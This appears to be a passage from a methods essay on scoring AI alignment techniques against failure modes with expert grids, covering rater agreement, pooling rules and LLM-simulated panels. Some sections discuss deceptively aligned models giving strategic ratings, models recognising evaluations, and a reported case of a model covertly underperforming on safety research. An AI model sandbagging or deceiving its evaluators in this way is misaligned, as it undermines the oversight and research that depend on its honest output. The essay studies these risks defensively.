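Suppose a developer is choosing between two pairs of techniques, RLHF with RLAIF and debate with representation engineering. In the invented figures used earlier, evaluation difficulty and early deceptive alignment each had a probability of 0.1 and never occurred together. Both techniques in the first pair failed with probability 0.066, and both in the second failed with probability 0.01. The grid's builder can change one of debate's cells at a time and see how the second pair's probability of joint failure changes.

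| Debate's cell | Original value | Trial value | Second pair fails together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation difficulty | 0.8 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Neither condition | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Early deceptive alignment | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.070 |

Only the last change makes debate with representation engineering the worse choice, so raters can leave the other two cells as rough marks, at least for this decision. For the remaining cell, the builder only needs to ask whether debate fails more than about 75% of the time under early deceptive alignment, because the ranking changes only above that rate. The exact number doesn't matter if every rater's highest plausible value is 50%, but if some raters say 90%, that cell deserves most of the discussion.

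Changing one cell at a time can miss cases where two modest errors together change the decision, so the builder should also try changing the most doubtful cells together. The quick marks might also be wrong. To check them, the builder could ask for numbers for five of the skipped cells, chosen at random. If several of those numbers fall on the wrong side of the threshold, the first pass was too rough a basis for deciding which questions to skip.

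If too many questions remain, Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting more people and dividing the questions among groups. Each group should take whole columns, so that the same people compare all the techniques under a given condition. Every group should also rate a few of the same cells, because otherwise the builder can't tell whether low scores come from a difficult condition or a pessimistic group.

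## Measuring disagreement between raters and combining their answers

Once several people have rated the same cells, the grid's builder has to measure how much they agree, find out why they differ and decide whether to combine their answers. The share of matching marks is a poor measure of agreement, because even raters who guess will often match. If two raters each put crosses in a random 60% of the cells and ticks in the rest, they will agree on about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the cells.

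### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

The seven-by-seven grid can serve as an example, because Dung and Mai in effect rated each cell twice, once in their table and once in their reasoning about each technique. If "may be prone" in the reasoning counts as a cross, the marks are distributed as follows:

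| | Crosses | Ticks | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 27 | 19 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 30 | 17 | 2 |

The two versions match in 46 of the 49 cells, so observed agreement is 0.939. Chance agreement is

(27 × 30 + 19 × 17 + 3 × 2) / 49² = 0.474,

which gives κ = (0.939 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474) = 0.88. Treating "may be prone" as a question mark hardly changes the result (0.89), and treating it as a tick raises it to 0.96.

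This shows only that one team was fairly consistent with itself. It isn't evidence that other experts would agree, and a team that made the same mistakes in its table and its reasoning would get a kappa of 1. The remaining differences can also matter when kappa is high. Two of the three mismatched cells belong to iterated amplification, and they determine whether it looks like one of the most robust techniques. The builder should therefore list the mismatched cells next to the statistic.

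Kappa can also be misleading for a single column. Suppose two raters each give dangerous generalization six crosses and one tick, but one gives the tick to Scientist AI and the other to representation engineering. They agree on five of the seven cells, or 71%. Chance agreement is (6 × 6 + 1 × 1) / 49 = 76%, so kappa is −0.17, even though the raters have nearly the same view of the column. Kappa is more informative for the whole grid, where the marks vary more.

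Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for more than two raters, or for scores on an ordered scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing answers and count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. If the cells hold probabilities, the builder has to decide what counts as a large difference. By subtraction, 0.01 and 0.1 are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.59, but the first pair differs by a factor of ten. Comparing the logarithms of the odds would treat the first pair as much further apart, which suits a grid better because small failure probabilities matter so much.

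### Where disagreements come from

Suppose one rater gives debate a 10% chance of failing under early deceptive alignment and another gives it 70%. The gap could have at least four causes, and discussion can remove some more easily than others.

The raters may have read the column differently. One might include models that hold back good arguments during training, while the other thinks only of models that lie to the judge. Discussing it should remove this difference completely, and the builder should then rewrite the column heading so that the difference doesn't come back.

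The raters may also have assumed different levels of AI capability. The builder can ask each rater to score debate again using the other's assumption. If their scores match at each level, the raters agree about debate and their different assumptions caused the original gap.

Disagreements that come from different evidence are harder to resolve. One rater may know of an experiment that the other hasn't read about, and sharing it will help. But they might still disagree about whether a result from a small model applies to a large one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong the evidence is against it. In a grid, this would distinguish a rater who answers 50% because there is no evidence from one who answers 50% because there is strong evidence on both sides.

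Differences in worldview are the hardest to remove. Some people trust a careful theoretical argument about systems that don't exist yet, while others give such arguments little weight until somebody demonstrates the problem, and an afternoon's discussion is unlikely to change either group's view.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts disputes about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast by whether they rest on definitional, factual, causal or moral premises. Moral premises matter less when raters give probabilities than when they give ticks and crosses, because a tick or cross requires deciding how large a chance of failure is acceptable, which no experiment can settle.

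### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey of AI risks as a Delphi study from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The experts took part anonymously. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated on five-point scales how vulnerable various groups were to the risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings, read one another's comments and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

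Ratings of vulnerability or responsibility counted as consensus only if at least 90% of them were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly the median. The main text defines that majority as more than 60%, but the supplement defines it as more than 50%.

Experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the consensus rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half of the experts chose 5, which automatically meets the supplement's majority requirement. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that more than half chose 3. But staying within one point is harder at the end of the scale, where only two ratings qualify instead of three.

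The experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", which for physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties. They disagreed most, and sharply, about the probability of the worst level, catastrophe. The disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than for risks such as cybercrime. Most cells in an alignment grid also lack such a record, so a builder should expect wide disagreement there even after several rounds.

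The comments on misalignment suggest a reason to ask about conditions and techniques separately. Some experts thought misalignment unlikely but possibly catastrophic, while others found it implausible with current kinds of AI. In a grid, these two groups would give misalignment different probabilities, but they might agree about which techniques would fail if it occurred.

Repeated rounds also did not fix a badly framed question. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the harm scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. The experts' comments showed that they had interpreted the question differently, and the researchers left this risk out of their main charts.

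Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could in principle settle most disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about who is responsible are largely about values. These results describe the experts' final positions, so they don't show how much reading one another's comments changed anyone's mind.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

An earlier project did measure how much people changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a joint study by people on opposite sides of the dispute, who tried in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about the danger from AI. There were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all specialists in the field. They read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change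 their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
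| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |

The forecasts for 2100 moved slightly closer together, but many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The groups agreed that powerful AI was coming, and their forecasts for the next thousand years weren't far apart. They disagreed mainly about how fast things would happen, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

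The disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary replied that this willingness may result from their position rather than cause it, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a bad guide.

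The best questions the participants found would do little to end the dispute. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer to one of the top questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

These forecasts predate today's AI systems, and the organisers picked people who strongly disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. The questions in a grid are also narrower, because its builder fixes the capability level and tells raters to assume the condition holds. This removes disputes about speed and about how common dangerous goals are, but the dispute over theoretical arguments would remain. It would affect cells such as debate under early deceptive alignment, where the case for a tick relies on a proof about idealised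 debaters.

Discussion can still be useful when nobody changes sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar had learned when a colleague's intuition was right and when their own was. In a grid, that would be a good reason to split a column into those two sets of cases.

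Discussion can also make people less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports this effect among experts on risks to New Zealand bays. This would often improve a grid, because raters' intervals tend to be too narrow.

### Rules for pooling

When raters still disagree, it may be best not to merge their answers. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, scientists don't agree on when merging is justified. The guide warns that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that the view is correct. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, adds that large differences may reflect separate schools of thought, and that it may be better to analyse how each affects the decision.

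The reasons for pooling raters' answers are mostly practical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* notes that a larger model often needs a single input. A developer comparing a grid's estimate with a fixed safety limit also eventually needs a single number.

Three simple ways to combine raters' probabilities are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The last converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), takes the *n*th root of the product of the *n* raters' odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

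| Three raters' answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The choice hardly matters when raters roughly agree. In the second row, the mean depends mostly on the third rater, while the median doesn't reflect how worried that rater is. In the third row, one extremely confident answer pulls the geometric mean of odds down from 0.5 to 0.01. This can easily happen in AI safety. In the reviews of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%. If we take Soares's estimate as exactly 77%, the mean of the two is 39%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.08%.

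The mean is the best default for a grid. It treats each rater as equally likely to be right, and one person's near-zero answer can't cancel everyone else's concern. However, a single alarmist can raise the result a great deal. The builder should choose a rule for combining answers before seeing them.

When raters give intervals, it is better to average their whole probability distributions than the endpoints, because this keeps some probability near each rater's answer. If one rater gives 0.01 to 0.05 and another gives 0.6 to 0.9, averaging the endpoints produces an interval from about 0.31 to 0.48, which overlaps neither rater's interval.

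Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that averaging experts' distributions also improves single best estimates. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions came close to the true number. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from averaging distributions first.

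### Weights from test questions

A grid builder could use Cooke's method, also called the classical model, to weight raters by their performance on questions with known answers instead of counting them equally. The method scores each expert on two qualities (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall inside an expert's intervals as often as they should. It is roughly the probability that an expert with reliable intervals would do at least as badly by chance. If seven of ten true answers fall outside someone's 90% intervals, that probability is about nine in a million. If two fall outside, it is 26%. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. The method weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and in its usual form it gives no weight to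 anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen threshold.

Such a filter could help, because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies that used the method were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert elicitation*). Good scores don't seem to be just luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel and found that chance could not produce differences as large as those between the real experts.

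Weighting beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the researchers tested both on the questions they had used to set the weights. That test favours weighting, so they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested both methods on the rest. Weighting then did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues added more studies.

Those wins are for the product of accuracy and informativeness, but equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.43 for weighting. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Weighting wins on the product because it produces much narrower distributions without losing much accuracy.

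Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke object that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the test on that same question. The objection is sound, but much of the favourable evidence comes from the person who devised the method.

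There are further reasons to be cautious about weighting raters by test performance in a grid. Suitable test questions are scarce, and a rater who accurately predicts next month's experiments may know little about systems far more capable than today's. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly leaves open whether the group with better forecasts for 2030 will deserve more trust about 2100. Weighting can also make the pooled answer depend on a single expert, so that it no longer reflects any disagreement.

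Equal weights are therefore a better starting point for a grid, where false confidence is more dangerous than a wide interval. If the builder has good test questions, they can repeat the calculation with unequal weights and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Why the order of pooling matters

Suppose one rater thinks that two techniques each fail with probability 0.1 under some condition, and another thinks that each fails with probability 0.5. Both consider the failures independent once the condition holds. The builder can combine their answers in two ways:

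- **Average the cells, then multiply.** Each technique's average is 0.3, so the joint failure probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- **Multiply, then average.** The first rater's joint failure probability is 0.01 and the second's is 0.25, and the average is 0.13.

The second answer is right for someone who thinks the two raters are equally likely to be right. Uncertainty about who is right acts as a shared cause, because both techniques are weak if the pessimist is right and strong if the optimist is right. Averaging the cells first removes this link between the techniques.

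The builder therefore learns something about one technique when the other fails, although each rater thinks the two failures are independent. If the first technique fails, the probability that the pessimist is right rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the second technique's chance of failing rises from 0.3 to 0.43.

The error grows with the number of techniques. For ten techniques with the same disagreement, averaging the cells first gives a joint failure probability of about six in a million, while multiplying first gives about one in 2,000, more than 80 times as high.

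This is an instance of a general theorem: averaging probability distributions does not preserve independence. Let the first rater have weight *w* and give the two techniques failure probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂. The second rater has weight 1 − *w* and gives them *b*₁ and *b*₂. If both raters consider the failures independent, then

average of the joint probabilities − product of the averages = *w*(1 − *w*)(*a*₁ − *b*₁)(*a*₂ − *b*₂).

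In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, the difference between 0.13 and 0.09. The difference is zero only if the raters agree about at least one technique or if one rater has all the weight. This difference plays the same role as the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, with raters in place of program inputs.

The difference can also be negative. Suppose two raters have each worked on a different one of the two techniques and trust their own more. One gives failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.1. Each rater's joint failure probability is 0.05, and so is the average, but averaging the cells first still gives 0.09. When specialists favor their own techniques, averaging the cells first can therefore make a pair of techniques look more likely to fail together than any of the specialists believes.

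Geometric pooling avoids the conflict. Colson and Cooke mention that its advocates value it for preserving independence. In the original example, taking the geometric mean of the raters' odds gives each technique a failure probability of 0.25, so the probability that both fail is 0.0625. Pooling the raters' probabilities for all four outcomes (both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, neither fails) gives the same figure.

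Two failures are linked for the builder even when every rater thinks they are independent, because each rater's belief assumes that the rater's own figures are right, and the builder doesn't know whose are. The best argument for the geometric method is that it may seem strange for a panel to link failures that all its members consider independent. But a rule that always preserves independence ignores the builder's uncertainty, and in the example it halves the estimated risk.

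Ticks and crosses can produce a similar conflict. Suppose three raters mark debate and representation engineering under the same failure mode.

| Rater | Debate | Representation engineering | Covered by the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ✓ | ✗ | Yes |
| Second | ✗ | ✓ | Yes |
| Third | ✗ | ✗ | No |
| Majority | ✗ | ✗ | Yes |

If the builder takes the majority mark in each cell, both techniques get a cross, so under the coverage rule the pair doesn't cover the failure mode, even though two of the three raters think it does.

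### Carrying each rater's grid to the conclusion

The remedy is to calculate the final result separately for each rater, using only that person's cells and condition probabilities, and then pool the results if a single number is needed. Murray and colleagues do something similar in their model of cybercrime. Their program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's estimates, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times.

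Another reason for this order is their warning that experts who estimate small parts of a problem may each imagine a different mechanism, so the combined estimates may describe no coherent scenario. In a grid, averaging cells might combine one rater's view of RLHF on current chatbots with another's view of debate on superintelligent systems.

Keeping raters' answers separate doesn't deal with a single rater's own uncertainty. Someone who answers 0.3 for two techniques might be unsure whether both are really 0.1 or both 0.5. Multiplying the best estimates will then again give 0.09 instead of 0.13. If a rater's intervals are wide, the builder should ask whether the same unknown fact would move several cells together. If so, that fact may deserve its own column.

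The published result should show the spread between raters as well as the average. Suppose five raters accept all but one of the invented figures used earlier to compare RLHF and RLAIF with debate and representation engineering. For the remaining figure, three say that debate fails 5% of the time under early deceptive alignment, and two say 80%.

| | RLHF with RLAIF | Debate with representation engineering |
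|---|---|---|
| Three raters | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Two raters | 0.066 | 0.070 |
| Average | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The average favours debate with representation engineering, but the separate results show that two of the five raters prefer RLHF with RLAIF. They also show that the developer doesn't have to settle the dispute before choosing. Choosing debate with representation engineering raises the failure probability by only 0.004 if those two raters are right, while choosing RLHF with RLAIF raises it by 0.056 if the other three are right.

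A confidence interval around the average can't replace this spread. Saeri and colleagues report an average 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects how precisely they measured the average, and it would shrink if they surveyed more people, however strongly those people disagreed. Jackson and colleagues observe that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves such disagreement implicit in its narratives and scenarios. A grid's builder can make it explicit by publishing each rater's ratings and reasons, anonymously if necessary, and the conclusion those ratings support.

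## Using language models as raters

A grid requires more answers than most builders can collect from people. A panel of 14 rating every cell of the seven-by-seven grid would have to give 686 estimates, not counting questions about pairs of techniques or the probability of each condition. The answers also go out of date as AI capability rises, because each one assumes a particular level of capability.

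Language models could answer the same questions quickly and cheaply, and answer them again whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this idea in *Scalable Delphi*. They note that a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### How a simulated panel works

In their version, language models play both the experts and the person who runs the discussion:

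1. The organiser describes the quantity to estimate and supplies the evidence.
2. A language model receives five different personas. For cybersecurity questions, these include a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer.
3. Each persona separately gives a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
4. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying which persona made them.
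5. Each persona reads the summary and revises its estimate. Steps 4 and 5 can repeat.
6. The organiser combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

### Tests against known answers

Nobody can check most of the probabilities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz began with checkable numbers from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which measure how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and had a panel predict it from the rest. The table gives the results for panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order.

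| Benchmark | Correlation with the true results | Average error (percentage points) | Error from guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The estimates were also well calibrated. When the researchers grouped similar predictions, the average prediction in a group differed from the average result by 1.6 to 4.1 points. The plausible ranges were much less reliable and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

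BountyBench is the closest of the three to a grid, because its results form a table of ten agents by three kinds of task, and the panel had to fill in a missing cell. But much of the high correlation comes from knowing that some kinds of task are easier than others. Within one kind of task, the correlation was only 0.71. Someone building a grid mostly needs this harder kind of comparison, because they want to know which techniques hold up against a given failure mode.

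The panels also relied heavily on being told which AI systems they were predicting. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each kind of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks. They reasonably take this as a sign that the estimates respond to evidence. But for a cell such as the one rating Scientist AI against collusion, a model has no track record and no measured results in neighbouring cells to use. These tests also used a single round, so they don't show whether revising the estimates between rounds improves accuracy.

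### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then reran three studies that had used human experts. One was the two-hour workshop on criminals using AI to write malware, where the two discussion groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of the group with the higher estimates, and Claude Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points away. GPT-5.1's result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the two human groups were small and disagreed with each other.

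In a 2025 study of ransomware by Barrett and colleagues, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. The panels also got the size of ransoms wrong. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five personas in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human medians.

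The third study, from 2019, was about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels estimated about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' own estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the models matched people best near a known baseline and worst on distant extrapolations, which make up most of the cells in an alignment grid.

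### Judging alignment research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a subject much closer to that of a grid rating alignment techniques. Its benchmark measures how often a model, given two AI safety research proposals, picks the same one as an experienced researcher.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four researchers were assigned to each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

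Discussion alone didn't fix this, since agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. Agreement improved only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Requiring the two scores to differ by at least two points raised it further, to 83% for proposals that answered the same question and 79% for those that answered different ones. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that passed both filters and let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs.

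Experienced researchers would agree with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well at other tasks evidently didn't guarantee doing well at this one. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

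Some of the failures look fixable. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points, so anyone using models to compare techniques should present each pair in both orders.

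The test gave both the researchers and the models little time, and both might score higher with more. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. The models produced a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) at most, with no discussion. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only one of five models that gained from extra effort in both formats tested.

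The labels are also preferences rather than facts, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right. The test is still relevant to grids, because a grid's ratings depend on expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Differences in such expectations were the most common identified cause of disagreement between researchers, at 23%.

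A difference in the available evidence helps reconcile the two projects' results. Lorenz and Fritz's panels did best when they could reason from a table of measured results, which the TASTE models didn't have. For now, a model filling in most of a grid wouldn't have one either.

### Hopes and reservations among risk modellers

The evidence was unsettled at the time of the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues summarise. Participants strongly wanted to find out whether simulated experts could replace or supplement human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Some worried that the approach was too new and lacked empirical support.

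Jackson and colleagues add that a model's estimates reflect its training data, which may be biased or open to manipulation. The estimates are also hard to validate, because groups of human experts differ too much to serve as a firm standard. Even an accurate simulated panel might have little influence on policymakers, who are used to relying on human experts. The researchers favour combining automated estimates with human oversight.

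### Why agreement between models means little

If five personas of one model all give debate a 20% chance of failing, a builder has much less reason to trust the figure than if five independent human raters had agreed on it. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The discussion therefore removed most of the variation between personas, and the spread that remained between them was far too narrow to use as an uncertainty interval.

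Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine model judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

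*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Shared errors are especially harmful in a grid because one model may fill in a whole column. Suppose three techniques each fail 40% of the time under some condition, independently, and a model that underestimates the condition's effect answers 20% for all three. The true probability that all three fail under that condition is 0.064, but the model's answers give 0.008, one eighth of that. Human raters can share a bias too, but a panel that includes a critic of each technique has a better chance of exposing it.

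### Models that rate their own training

A chatbot that fills in the RLHF row is usually rating a method used to train it. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about circularity. They also warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and could give biased or strategic answers.

The bias could arise without deception, since a model's training data may include its developer's favourable descriptions of a technique, or raters may have rewarded reassuring answers during training. It is more troubling in the column for early deceptive alignment. A model that is only pretending to be aligned has a reason to give safe ratings to the techniques that failed to correct it, so its answers are least trustworthy when deceptive alignment is present.

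A builder also cannot assume that a model will work equally well on every subject. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

A builder can test a language model for favouritism by removing a technique's name from its full description and checking whether the score changes. The builder can also compare the model's scores with human raters' scores for each technique. If the model is 5 points more lenient than people on most techniques and 30 points more lenient on RLHF, the builder should discard its RLHF scores. Neither check would catch a model that recognised the technique from its description and was equally lenient about everything.

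### Where models can help now

The best-supported use of language models is testing questions before people see them. The ransom mistake came from an ambiguous briefing that could have confused human experts too, and it took little effort to find and correct. A builder could give every cell's question to several models and reword any question whose answers reflect different interpretations.

Models can also draft the strongest arguments for a high score and for a low score in each cell. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' reasons covered broadly the same considerations as the human experts'. Raters should see these drafts only after making their first private estimates.

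Using language models to suggest missing columns is sensible even without much direct evidence, because people can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, while an unlisted condition can undermine the whole grid. Using them to check consistency is sensible for a similar reason. A model that compared each mark in the seven-by-seven grid with the reasoning behind it might have flagged the cells where the two conflict, and the builder could have confirmed each conflict by rereading a paragraph.

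Simulated panels may also help keep a grid current. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. After an important alignment experiment, a builder could rerun a simulated panel with and without the result, then consult the human raters again about the cells whose ratings changed most.

The evidence doesn't yet support using models' scores as the final values in a grid, or using them to choose between two techniques that people rate about equally. A builder who still wants to publish models' scores should list them separately from people's scores, with the name and version of each model. Pooling scores from five personas of one model equally with scores from five people would give that model half the weight.

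## Filling and correcting cells with experimental results

Some cells can draw on experiments as well as judgment. If researchers can create a failure mode on purpose, they can train models under it and count how often a technique fails. The grid's builder then has to combine that count with the raters' estimate.

### From test results to a cell value

The simplest method treats the raters' estimate as if it came from earlier tests. Suppose the raters give a technique a 0.3 chance of failing under some condition, and the builder decides that this is worth ten observations, three of them failures. Researchers then test 20 models under the condition, and two fail. The new cell value is

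(3 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 0.17.

The surer the raters are, the more observations their estimate should count as. Statisticians usually describe uncertainty about a proportion with a beta distribution, which gives an estimate of 0.3 that counts as ten observations an 80% interval of about 0.13 to 0.49. The builder can therefore choose the number of observations whose interval best matches the raters' own. The 20 tests narrow the ten-observation interval to about 0.09 to 0.26. They would have moved the estimate to 0.12 if it had counted as only two observations, and to 0.27 if it had counted as 100.

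Each observation should be a separately trained model, because the cell holds the share of such models that would turn out unsafe. Twenty questions to one model count as one observation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds. Under one instruction, some never showed an unwanted persona, while others showed it in up to 90% of their answers.

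### When tests should count for less

A test on a current chatbot is weak evidence about a far more capable system. If a cell assumes such a system, the builder can count each test as a fraction of an observation. If that fraction is one quarter, the 20 tests add five observations and half a failure, and the estimate is 3.5 / 15 = 0.23 instead of the 0.17 they give with full weight.

Before the tests, the builder can choose the fraction by asking raters what they would answer if two of the 20 models failed. A rater who would move from 0.3 to 0.25 is treating each test as a sixth of an observation.

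Tests that are easy to repeat also need a cap on their total weight, because a model too weak to deceive anyone will pass every test for deception, however many times researchers run it. If 2,000 models pass and each pass counts as a quarter of an observation, the value drops to 3 / 510, or about 0.006. If tests on current models count for at most ten observations in total, the value falls no lower than 3 / 20 = 0.15. For early deceptive alignment, a cap near zero may be right until models can plausibly fail the tests.

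Other results deserve less weight because a confound explains most of the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A grid builder who had entered the first result would have had to remove it.

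### Ten measured failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes close to providing a ready-made list of columns with measured results. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

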